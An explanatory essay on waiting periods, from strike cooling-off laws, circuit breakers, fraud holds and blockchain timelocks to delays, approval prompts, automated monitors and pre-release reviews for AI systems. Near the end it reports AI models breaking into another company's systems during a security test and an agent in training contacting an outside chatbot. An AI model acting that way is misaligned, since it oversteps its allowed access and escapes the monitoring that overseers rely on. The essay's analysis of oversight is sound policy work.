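All these results look more certain than they are. A province's rule applies to every contract signed there, so thousands of contracts provide only as much evidence as a few dozen changes in the law. If a province lengthens its wait just before a recession, a hundred contracts may all reflect the same coincidence. Campolieti, Hebdon and Dachis (2014) allowed for this when they re-examined the 1978–2008 period in *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strike Activity and Wage Settlements*. They found that the bargaining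 laws they studied had no statistically significant effect on how often strikes happened. Without the correction, their results were similar to those of earlier researchers.

Dachis and Hebdon also warned that provinces often adopt such laws when strikes are unusually common or rare, which can distort the estimates.

Little research on modern laws seems to have followed, and the Canadian panel studies all predate the methods that correct for staggered-adoption bias. The most recent study, *An event study analysis of the effects of collective bargaining legislation* (Campolieti, 2023), examines Canada's original conciliation and cooling-off law of 1907. It uses data from 1901 to 1915 to compare industries the law covered with industries it did not. This design is better than most, but the study measures how long strikes lasted and how many working days were lost, not how many strikes the law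 prevented. Unions and employers today also bargain under very different laws.

### What happened after Taft-Hartley injunctions

Presidents have used Taft-Hartley's emergency procedure 37 times, according to Transport Topics' *Why Biden Says He Won't Invoke Taft-Hartley in Port Strike*. The two sides settled in about half of those cases, and workers went ahead with a strike in nine.

We can learn little from that record about whether the wait helped. The average American strike between 1970 and 1989 lasted 45 days, so many disputes would have ended within 80 days anyway. The disputes that reach a president are probably harder than average, but nobody knows how many would have settled without an injunction.

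Among the 16 injunctions from 1948 to mid-1962 for which LeRoy and Johnson give outcomes, disputes were settled within the 80 days more often when a strike had already begun. Thirteen of the injunctions came during a strike, and eight of those disputes were settled in time. The other three came before a strike. None of those disputes was fully settled in time, and two ended in strikes. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what the bargaining model predicts, because a union learns how much the employer will endure from a strike that has run for weeks, but not from a waiting period before any strike.

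The 1959 steel strike had lasted three months when a court ordered 500,000 people back to work in October, and the dispute was settled before the injunction ran out. The industry had prepared by building up stocks of steel, which stood at 24.8 million tons when the strike began. At the time of the court case, 10 million tons were left.

A 1961 study for the U.S. Department of Labor concluded that steel strikes usually did less economic damage than people claimed, partly because customers stocked up beforehand and mills caught up afterwards. It also found that workers who had to put off their demands were as likely to grow angrier as to calm down. The vote on the employer's last offer did little to prevent strikes either. Time's *Taft-Hartley*, an account from the Eisenhower years, noted that union members had never overruled their leaders in one of these ballots.

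LeRoy and Johnson argue that the injunctions mainly weakened unions, which fared badly in later bargaining in nearly every case. They want the procedure abolished or limited to threats to national defence, and they have no comparison group. Their evidence is therefore weaker than the Canadian wage studies, which contradict each other. An injunction can still help people outside the dispute. It guarantees up to 80 days of production, which gives a hospital or power station time to stock up even if the strike goes ahead on day 81.

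### When extra time can help

In the bargaining example, waiting failed because the union learned nothing from it. Suppose instead that on the fifth day the company opens its accounts to a mediator whom both sides trust. If the mediator confirms that the company is struggling, the union can accept the lower offer without a strike. If the mediator finds that the company is prosperous, the company has nothing left to gain by holding out. Either way, the union learns in five days what it would otherwise have learned from a 30-day strike. A prosperous company may refuse to open its books, but if struggling companies usually agree, a refusal suggests that the company is prosperous.

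This may be why conciliation has a slightly better record than waiting alone. Dachis and Hebdon found that mandatory conciliation reduced the number of strikes by about a fifth on one measure and two-fifths on another, but the 2014 correction later cast doubt on such results. *The Effects of Public Policy on Strike Duration* (Gunderson and Melino, 1990), a study of 7,546 Canadian strikes from 1967 to 1985, also linked conciliation to less time on strike per negotiation.

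Dachis and Hebdon found that strikes under mandatory conciliation were 41 percent longer on average. This may be because conciliation prevented short strikes, not because it made any strike longer. Suppose five strikes last 20 days and five last 100, for an average of 60 days. If conciliation prevents four of the short ones, the average rises to 87 days, but the total falls from 600 days to 520.

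A strike vote can also reveal whether members will support their leaders. Gunderson and Melino found that a mandatory vote was the only rule that substantially shortened strikes. Cramton and colleagues took the fall in strikes under mandatory votes as a sign that some earlier strikes had lacked majority support. Dachis and Hebdon found more strikes where votes were mandatory, but they gave that result little weight because every province had required votes for at least a decade, and a nationwide change in strikes could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

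Cramton and colleagues suggest that compulsory procedures add so little partly because unions and employers already use mediators and delays when they expect them to help. When dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, President Biden declined to seek an injunction. The strike ended after three days, when the two sides agreed on pay and extended the old contract until January to negotiate the rest.

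A waiting period can do harm if unions and employers expect the government to settle the dispute when it ends. Dachis and Hebdon found that after a government order settled a Canadian public-sector contract, the odds of freely negotiating the next one were two-thirds lower, and the odds of another order were more than three times as high. Some of those unions and employers were probably already on bad terms. Even so, an American railroad or rail union that expects Congress to take its side has good reason to reject every offer until the last waiting period ends.

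## Can a delay restrain fast automated systems?

A delay can restrain even very fast software if someone can use the time. In May 2010, a five-second pause gave buyers a chance to return to a collapsing futures market. In April 2022, a malicious code change was publicly visible for about a day before it emptied Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, but nobody stopped it.

### The five-second pause

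The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account that two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published that September.

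High-frequency traders' algorithms bought some of the contracts at first, then tried to sell them. MacKenzie reports in *The Five-Second Pause* that in 14 seconds these algorithms bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Most of this volume was the same contracts changing hands, but the selling program set its sales at nine percent of volume. The burst alone therefore led it to sell about 2,400 more contracts, when the fastest traders had added only about 200 to their holdings.

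By 2:45:28 p.m., the E-mini price had fallen by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading for five seconds because a chain of automatic sell orders threatened to push the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange restarted the market afterward with an auction, as it did every morning. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 they had almost returned to their earlier level.

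Buyers used the five-second pause, and it worked without any change in the behaviour of the selling program that had started the trouble. That program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

In five seconds, a person can notice a bargain and press a button, but not find out why the price fell. People take about 0.14 seconds to react to a sudden sound, and computers can act much faster. MacKenzie notes that one London trading platform could process an order in 124 microseconds, which would allow about 40,000 orders, one after another, in five seconds.

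The price had been falling for minutes and turned almost as soon as trading resumed, which suggests that the pause helped, though buyers might have returned anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. There was no such news that afternoon, so traders mainly needed to see that other people were still willing to buy.

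The stock market had no pause of this kind. Many trading firms' systems shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and staff at other firms pressed a stop button. Some feared they had missed news of a catastrophe, while others suspected a fault in their data. Each firm had good reason to stop, but when they all withdrew their orders, the remaining sellers had almost nobody to trade with. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels.

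The existing market-wide halt did not take effect because it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which dropped by about 9 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, since that part of the rule did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

American exchanges now set price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, the band extends 5 percent above and below the recent average price during most of the day. Trades cannot take place outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

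The exchanges also tightened the market-wide rule. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13 percent fall stops it for another 15. Neither halt can begin after 3:25 p.m. or happen twice in a day. A 20 percent fall closes the market until the next day.

These halts used to be longer. The first version, in 1988, stopped trading for one or two hours, depending on the size of the fall. In 1996 the exchanges cut this to 30 and 60 minutes because better technology let them handle a surge of orders sooner, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges wrote it with FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, and took advice from large trading firms. The report covers the four halts of March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 was driving share prices down.

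| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Exchange staff opened a shared conference call before each halt and kept it going until every share was trading again. During each 15-minute halt, traders entered and cancelled orders for the reopening auctions. CME staff had to stop futures trading by hand after hearing the announcement on the call, which took about a minute each time. Some 4,400 contracts traded during these delays.

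The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but the evidence that they calmed it is thin. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most erratic, so prices would probably have steadied somewhat anyway. The Working Group also concluded that volatility had returned to the levels of January 2020, but its own analysis showed this only for exchange-traded funds. For other shares, volatility settled at the level of the turbulent weeks around the halts.

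*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used detailed trading records and a comparison group, in a difference-in-differences design, and found that volatility and the cost of trading rose just after the market reopened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Some of them may have used the break to look for bargains, as buyers of futures had in 2010.

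A trading halt can be useful without reversing a fall in prices, because bad news may justify lower prices. South Korea's market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading twice on 23 June 2026, and the main share index still closed nearly 10 percent down, according to Saxo's *Options Brief* (2026).

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trading halt that traders can see coming may cause the panic it is meant to stop. Someone who needs to sell today would normally spread the sales over several hours. If trading might halt in ten minutes, it is safer to sell everything now, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

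Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that it can happen even when every investor is calm and well informed. Their model has an optimist and a pessimist. While the market is open, the share price is an average of what each thinks the share is worth, weighted by their wealth. If the optimist values a share at $100 and has 80 percent of the wealth, and the pessimist values it at $90, the price is

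0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $90 = $98.

Optimists in the model borrow to buy extra shares, which is safe only if they can sell quickly when prices fall. They can't sell once the market closes, so they must sell shares and repay their loans before then, and the pessimist has to be willing to hold those shares. The closing price is therefore $90. The last $8 of the fall is unrelated to news about the company. Optimists expect this and start to sell as the price nears the threshold for a halt, which makes a halt more likely.

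The effect is larger when there are few pessimists. If the two investors had equal wealth, the price before the halt would be $95, and the drop would be only $5. Regulators usually choose a threshold by looking at past price falls. In the model, if those falls come from years without a halt, the threshold will look harder to reach than it will be once the halt exists.

In this model the market stays closed for the rest of the day, which is much harsher than a 15-minute break. It also started from a market with no flaws for a halt to correct. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found that halts harm investors overall when people trade mainly to share risk, but can help when people trade on irrational beliefs.

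The same team tested the model on E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the market fell towards a threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp drops became more likely and trading increased. Volatility also rose faster close to the threshold. These results fit the magnet effect, but the market gets near a 7 percent fall only on very bad days, when prices would be volatile even without a circuit breaker.

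China provides a better comparison. A rule that took effect there on 1 January 2016 halted trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for about 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January.

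In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared those days with a period before the rule when the index also fell far enough that it would have triggered a halt. Under the rule, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a threshold, but approaching the same level had no significant effect in the earlier period. Traders also became more eager to trade immediately, while the supply of orders they could trade against did not grow. However, ordinary volatility did not rise. The result also depends on two crashes, since the whole episode lasted four trading days.

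China's thresholds were also unusually close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, whereas in the United States it takes a further fall of six points to trigger a second short halt. The United States had made a similar mistake. In October 1997, a 30-minute halt began when the Dow was down only 4.5 percent. The index fell again as soon as trading resumed, and 24 minutes later a second halt closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds.

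However, researchers at WFE, the global trade body for exchanges, found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020 instead of rushing to sell. The Working Group noted that the S&P 500 fell by 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent threshold for a halt, and by 12.2 percent on 16 March without reaching the next threshold of 13 percent.

Near misses are weak evidence against a magnet effect, which would make a halt more likely but not certain. On 16 March the index reached the threshold one second after the opening, which left no time for a rush during the session. Exchanges also have an interest in defending their own rules. Even so, the American evidence gives little reason to think that a short halt with a distant threshold causes panic. The danger seems greatest when the threshold is close and the market may stay shut for a long time.

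### What traders do with a pause

Pauses in single shares are far more common than pauses in whole markets, but researchers disagree about their effects too. In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found that pauses on the American exchange Nasdaq helped traders work out the right price during the break but made prices less stable afterwards. In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada found that pauses on the Tokyo exchange reduced volatility and made trading cheaper.

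Differences in study design may explain part of the disagreement. Hautsch and Horvath compared paused shares with shares that had moved in a similar way before the rule existed, so other changes in the market could have affected the result. Kasahara and Yamada used the fact that Tokyo's rule sets its limits in yen instead of percentages. A limit of 30 yen, for example, is 3 percent of a 1,000-yen share but 2 percent of a 1,500-yen share. The second share will have more pauses for reasons unrelated to its business, which is close to assigning pauses at random.

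*NASDAQ Trading Halts*, an older study, suggests that the chance to exchange information matters more than the stop itself. It looked at shares that the exchange had halted because of company news. Some reopened the same day, after traders had posted provisional prices for five minutes, and their volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level. Others reopened the next day after 90 minutes of provisional prices, and the rise was much smaller. Traders also had a night to absorb the news about those shares, so the extra 85 minutes may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern resembles Imas and colleagues' experiments, in which waiting helped only people who already had something to think about.

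### Holding suspicious payments

Most British bank transfers arrive within seconds, and a fraudster can move the money on almost as fast. A right to cancel afterwards, like the one for online purchases, would do little good because the thief won't give a refund, so the bank has to act before the money leaves.

Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed British banks to hold a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline, the end of the next business day, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding their customer. A bank may use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and decide whether to send the money. It must also cover any interest or charges that the delay causes the customer.

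This is a review period, and its effect depends mostly on what the bank does during it. Some victims will have second thoughts if left alone, but a scammer can stay on the phone and coach them to reassure the bank. A call from bank staff who know the scammers' usual scripts may break that influence, while three days without contact might just give the scammer longer to prepare the victim.

There seems to be no published estimate of how far the power has reduced losses, and one would be hard to produce. On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the power took effect, banks became required to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 each. This gave them a much stronger reason to stop suspicious payments, so a fall in losses after October could be due to either change.

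The benefit also depends on how well banks choose which payments to hold. For example, if a bank held 1,000 payments, of which 100 were frauds averaging £2,000, and its staff stopped half of the frauds, it would save £100,000 and delay 900 honest payments, or one for every £111 saved. That would be worthwhile if the delays only made birthday presents late, but not if many of the 900 payments were for house purchases.

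In late 2021, thieves used fake text messages to take over the accounts of about 790 customers of the Singapore bank OCBC, who lost S$13.7 million. The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the country's banks responded in January 2022 by requiring a wait of at least 12 hours before a customer can use a new device to approve transactions. During the wait, the bank alerts the customer, who can call to stop an attack.

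A 12-hour wait gives the victim a better chance to respond than a shorter one. If a thief registers a phone at 10 p.m., an eight-hour wait would end at 6 a.m., when the victim may still be asleep, while a 12-hour wait would last until 10 a.m. But the wait also delays payments by people who have lost or broken a phone and need to pay someone that day.

National figures can't show whether Singapore's waiting period for new devices worked. Scam losses reported to the country's police rose from about S$661 million in 2022 to S$1.1 billion in 2024, but in most cases the victims sent the money themselves, and the waiting period doesn't protect people who are using their own phones.

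Other countries are considering delays that cover those payments too. In February 2026, the Reserve Bank of India said it would consult on delaying the crediting of some digital payments and adding extra checks for groups such as older customers. Delaying all payments of a certain kind would catch scams that a bank's software misses, but it would also slow down honest payers.

### Publishing a code change before it runs

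A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out transactions automatically. Some control hundreds of millions of dollars, and many let the owners of a project's tokens vote on changes to the code. A bad change can cause everyone to lose their money in a single transaction that no bank or court can easily reverse.

Many projects guard against this with a timelock, which publishes an approved change and prevents it from running until a fixed period has passed. At Compound, a lending project, the minimum is two days. During that time, anyone can read the new code. Users who dislike it can withdraw their money, which is valuable because they don't have to persuade anyone else. If the project has given someone the power to cancel, that person can stop the change.

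Beanstalk had a weaker delay. Its rules let an emergency change take effect one day after someone proposed it, if two-thirds of the votes were in favour. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this rule to pass a change that handed over the project's funds. The total loss was about $182 million.

The proposal had been public since the day before, but nobody acted on it in time. Anyone watching only the vote count would have seen little cause for alarm, because the attacker gained the deciding votes at the last moment. To spot the danger, someone had to read the code and understand what it would do. The wait also came at the wrong stage, before the vote was settled. The change took effect as soon as it passed, so users had no time to leave once they knew it was coming.

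A timelock after the vote would have given them that warning, but someone would still have had to read it. When Beanstalk restarted in August 2022, it relied on a group of keyholders who had to sign each change. This made specific people responsible for checking changes, but it also meant having to trust them.

Delays can also hold up people trying to prevent harm. In September 2021, a faulty update at Compound began giving some users far too many tokens. The developers soon noticed, but any repair had to go through the project's normal process, which took about seven days. Tokens worth tens of millions of dollars stayed at risk in the meantime. A project can avoid this by letting a trusted group switch off payments immediately but not rewrite the code. An emergency route that allows any change, like Beanstalk's, is as useful to thieves as it is to developers making repairs.

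### How long is long enough?

For a delay that relies on a checker, the minimum length follows from the checker's work:

time to notice + time to judge + time to stop the act < length of the delay.

This formula does not include the software's speed. A program that can empty an account in a millisecond does not need a longer hold than one that takes an hour, as long as the hold begins before the money moves. Speed matters more for a trading halt, which begins only after prices have fallen, so starting the halt too late can cause larger losses than making it too short.

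A delay also can't ensure that every change is reviewed if software produces changes faster than people can check them. Suppose a program proposes ten code changes a day, and each takes a reviewer four hours to read. Four reviewers working eight hours a day can read eight changes, so the backlog grows by two a day. With a two-day timelock, changes start to take effect unread after about eight days, and from then on roughly one in five does. A four-day timelock would only postpone this until about the sixteenth day. Hiring a fifth reviewer, or limiting the program to eight changes a day, would let reviewers keep up without a longer timelock.

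## Which of these lessons apply to delays on AI systems?

Delays on AI systems are most likely to help when someone uses the time to examine the planned act or learn more about it, as officials do when they review mergers. A delay may also let the person instructing the system calm down, but it has no known similar effect on the software itself. The weak point is the checking, since in one large test, people who had to approve a coding agent's commands let through 86 percent of the dangerous ones.

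### Delays on what agents do

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. The simplest way to slow one down is to make it stop for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. This hold has no fixed length. It ends as soon as the user answers, which may be immediately, and if the user never answers, the agent does not act.

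Anthropic has since moved many users away from this arrangement. In "auto mode", a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and an October update announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

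Agents' payments may also run into holds that legislators designed for people. British banks' power to hold payments covers only suspected fraud, so it would not catch an agent that misread an invoice and paid ten times the bill. A spending hold could catch that error. For example, a user might let an agent spend up to $50 freely and make anything larger wait a day. That delay would do little harm when booking a hotel for next month, but the user would miss out on the last seat on tonight's train.

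### Delays on releases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the life of an advanced model into research, staff use and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, the company reviews the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. During staff use, employees try the model on real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.

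Holds under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* end when a condition is met, not after a set number of days. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model rated "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in September 2026. A condition has an advantage over a deadline because it cannot expire while reviewers are still working, but somebody has to judge whether the developer has met it. At OpenAI, the people who judge this all belong to the organisation that wants to release the model. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

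OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will evaluate the company's models and safeguards: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House group called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

Three bills in Congress would go further, though none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or the public used them, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised,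 required developers to publish a report on a model's risks "before or when" they deployed it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A developer could meet that requirement by publishing the report on release day, which would give notice without delaying the release.

Review before release is officially voluntary for now. A June 2026 executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to licensing anyway, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise those actions. In August, Schiff and four other Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A developer that does not know the standard cannot tell how long it will have to wait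 or what would end the wait.

Deadlines make the wait predictable, but they can also let a release go ahead before the review is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate models before release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the institute concluded that the rule would constrain them only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to finish evaluations on time. Federal law similarly lets gun dealers complete a sale if the background check isn't finished by its deadline.

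| Delay | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval step for an agent | The user | The agent does not act |
| OpenAI's reviews between stages | The company's leaders | The model stays at its current stage |
| Approval under the MONITOR Act | The government | The developer cannot release the model |
| CAISI evaluation with a deadline | CAISI | The developer can release the model |

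### Would anything cool off?

A cooling-off effect depends on a feeling that fades, and nobody has identified anything in an AI model like anger that fades overnight. Given the same instructions and information, a model will choose in much the same way tomorrow as today. Its answers do vary between attempts, but a second attempt is as likely to differ after one second as after a day. An agent can also get stuck on a bad plan during a long task, but restarting it with a clean record may fix that without a wait.

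A delay could, however, protect the person giving the instructions. Suppose an employee leaves a meeting furious and tells an agent to delete a shared project and send every client an angry email. Doing this by hand might take two hours, and the employee might calm down halfway through. An agent could finish in a minute, which removes the time people used to have to reconsider. Holding mass deletions and mass emails for a few hours would restore that time.

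That argument is plausible but untested, and the experiments on anger give it only modest support. The employee could also write to the clients without the agent, much as someone who already owns a gun can use it while waiting for another. A cooling-off period would do less for release decisions, because companies plan them for months, as unions plan strikes. Executives might still rush a release after a rival's surprise launch.

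### What could people learn during the wait?

Gaining new information is a better reason to delay, if the wait produces any. A developer learns very little by leaving a model unused for 30 days, but staff who use it during that time can find faults that tests missed.

How much a trial reveals depends on how rare the fault is. If a model fails dangerously in a share p of tasks, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tasks is

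1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose staff give a new model 1,000 tasks a day for 30 days. If it fails once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 95 percent chance that the failure occurs during the trial. If it fails once in a million, the chance is 3 percent, and doubling the trial to 60 days raises it only to 6 percent. If the public gives the model ten million tasks a day after release, that rarer failure would occur about ten times a day. A longer trial is therefore a poor way to find very rare failures, and it reveals even common ones only if somebody notices them. Testers who try to provoke failures can find some of them sooner.

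A trial by staff also carries risks, because it exposes the company's live systems to the model while the public is still waiting. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI described the move from research to staff use as a large change in risk.

### Who could step in?

Of the evidence on people, the findings about outside review apply most directly to AI systems. An evaluator can test a model before its release, just as an antitrust official can question customers before a merger closes. The larger effect may come before the review, as it seems to with mergers, because a developer that expects a serious evaluation might fix or drop a model before submitting it. No one has measured this for AI, and a developer might instead evade the review. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered new or "substantially modified" models, which would give companies a reason to release improvements in small steps.

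A review before release also comes too late for some of the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this. In September, an agent still in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. A hold on public release would not have delayed either incident. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before staff use, but both incidents happened before that stage.

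OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a check at that earlier stage. It argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, before continuing it. The company admits that it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The September incident also provides rare timings for the three steps any checker must complete. Monitoring software noticed the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job two and a half hours later. A one-hour hold on the agent's messages would have expired before then. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which shortens the last step but not the time people need to decide whether to give the order.

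### Could the wait outlast the danger?

Some waiting periods work on people because an offer expires or a chance passes before the wait ends. A short hold will seldom outlast an AI agent's opportunity, because the agent can repeat a request every hour with almost no effort. But it can still outlast the opportunity of someone exploiting the agent. If a fraudster has tricked an agent into paying a false invoice, holding the payment for a day may give the real supplier enough time to ask where the money is.

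The strongest case for delaying the release of an AI model is in cybersecurity. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous while those flaws remain unfixed, so delaying its public release gives defenders time to fix them. This works only if defenders can use the model, or one like it, during the delay, and if attackers cannot get an equally good one elsewhere.

### Who bears the burden?

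Waiting periods affect people partly because waiting is inconvenient. An AI agent loses nothing by waiting, so the burden falls on its user, who can often switch off the checks that impose the delay.

Many users of AI coding agents avoid having to approve each command. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Sixty-two percent had bypassed the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. The burden imposed by abortion and gun laws reduces the number of people who go through with the act, whereas the burden of approval prompts reduces the number of checks, while the agent does as much as before.

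### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are for routine commands, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. To find out whether people were reading, Anthropic needed requests that nobody should approve.

The researchers had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The researchers then gave the same commands to the automated check.

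| | Dangerous commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, about 5 percent, so adding a person's approval to the check would have given very little extra protection.

Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". Some of the drop may instead come from differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner than people who read.

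Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers were also not protecting their own work, and someone with a real customer database to lose might look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out how often the automated check stopped harmless commands, so a program that blocked everything would score 100 percent.

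Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own settings, so people who approve by hand may be doing different work from those who use auto mode.

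People do pay attention to some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of them probably want a different design and have no safety concern, but they must have read the plan to know that. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and gives the user much more to weigh than the fiftieth request to run a command. Asking users to approve the plan, and asking again before anything irreversible, would probably protect them better than asking fifty times in between.

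### When there is more to check than time

Suppose a company holds 200 agent actions a day for review, and its staff have time to check 50 properly. Four of the 200 are harmful, and a proper check recognises 80 percent of the harmful actions it covers. The number caught each day is

harmful actions × share that staff check × share they recognise.

If staff pick 50 at random, they catch 4 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8 a day. Lengthening the hold from one day to three doesn't change any of these numbers. The 150 actions that nobody checked on Monday take effect on Thursday instead of Tuesday.

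Better selection does change the result. If the company ranks actions by how much money they involve, whether anyone can undo them and whether the recipient is new, the riskiest 50 might include three of the four harmful ones. Staff would then catch 2.4 a day. The other 150 could go ahead immediately, since holding them doesn't protect anyone.

| Policy | Harmful actions that staff check | Share they recognise | Caught per day |
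|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random, one-day hold | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 50 at random, three-day hold | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Glance at all 200 | 4 | 14% | 0.6 |
| Riskiest 50, one-day hold | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |

If staff who rush through everything do about as well as Anthropic's testers, as assumed in the third row, they would catch fewer harmful actions than colleagues who carefully checked a random quarter of the actions. The company could instead refuse any action that nobody had checked. With random selection, that would stop three more harmful actions a day on average, along with 147 harmless ones.

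A longer hold does help when the work comes in bursts. If 200 actions arrive on Monday and no more until Friday, staff who can check 50 a day have time to check them all. Using a fixed rule to choose which actions to check also has a weakness, because people learn the rule. If every payment above $1,000 gets a check, a fraudster will try to make the agent send ten payments of $900. Using ten of the 50 daily checks on randomly chosen actions would give the company some chance of noticing.

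Merger officials already select cases this way. Evaluators of AI models have far fewer cases. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. Assessing a model is much harder than approving a payment, though, and a surge of releases could overwhelm a small agency.

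### What delays cost, and how defenders reply

The most obvious drawback of delays is that they make AI systems less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user cannot start a large task and walk away if the agent needs approval for every step. Anthropic says business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more code changes, though the most active teams may have been the first to adopt it. A natural solution is to delay only actions that are hard to undo. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* already does this, letting auto mode's automated check handle all his own coding but switching back to manual approval for work that affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

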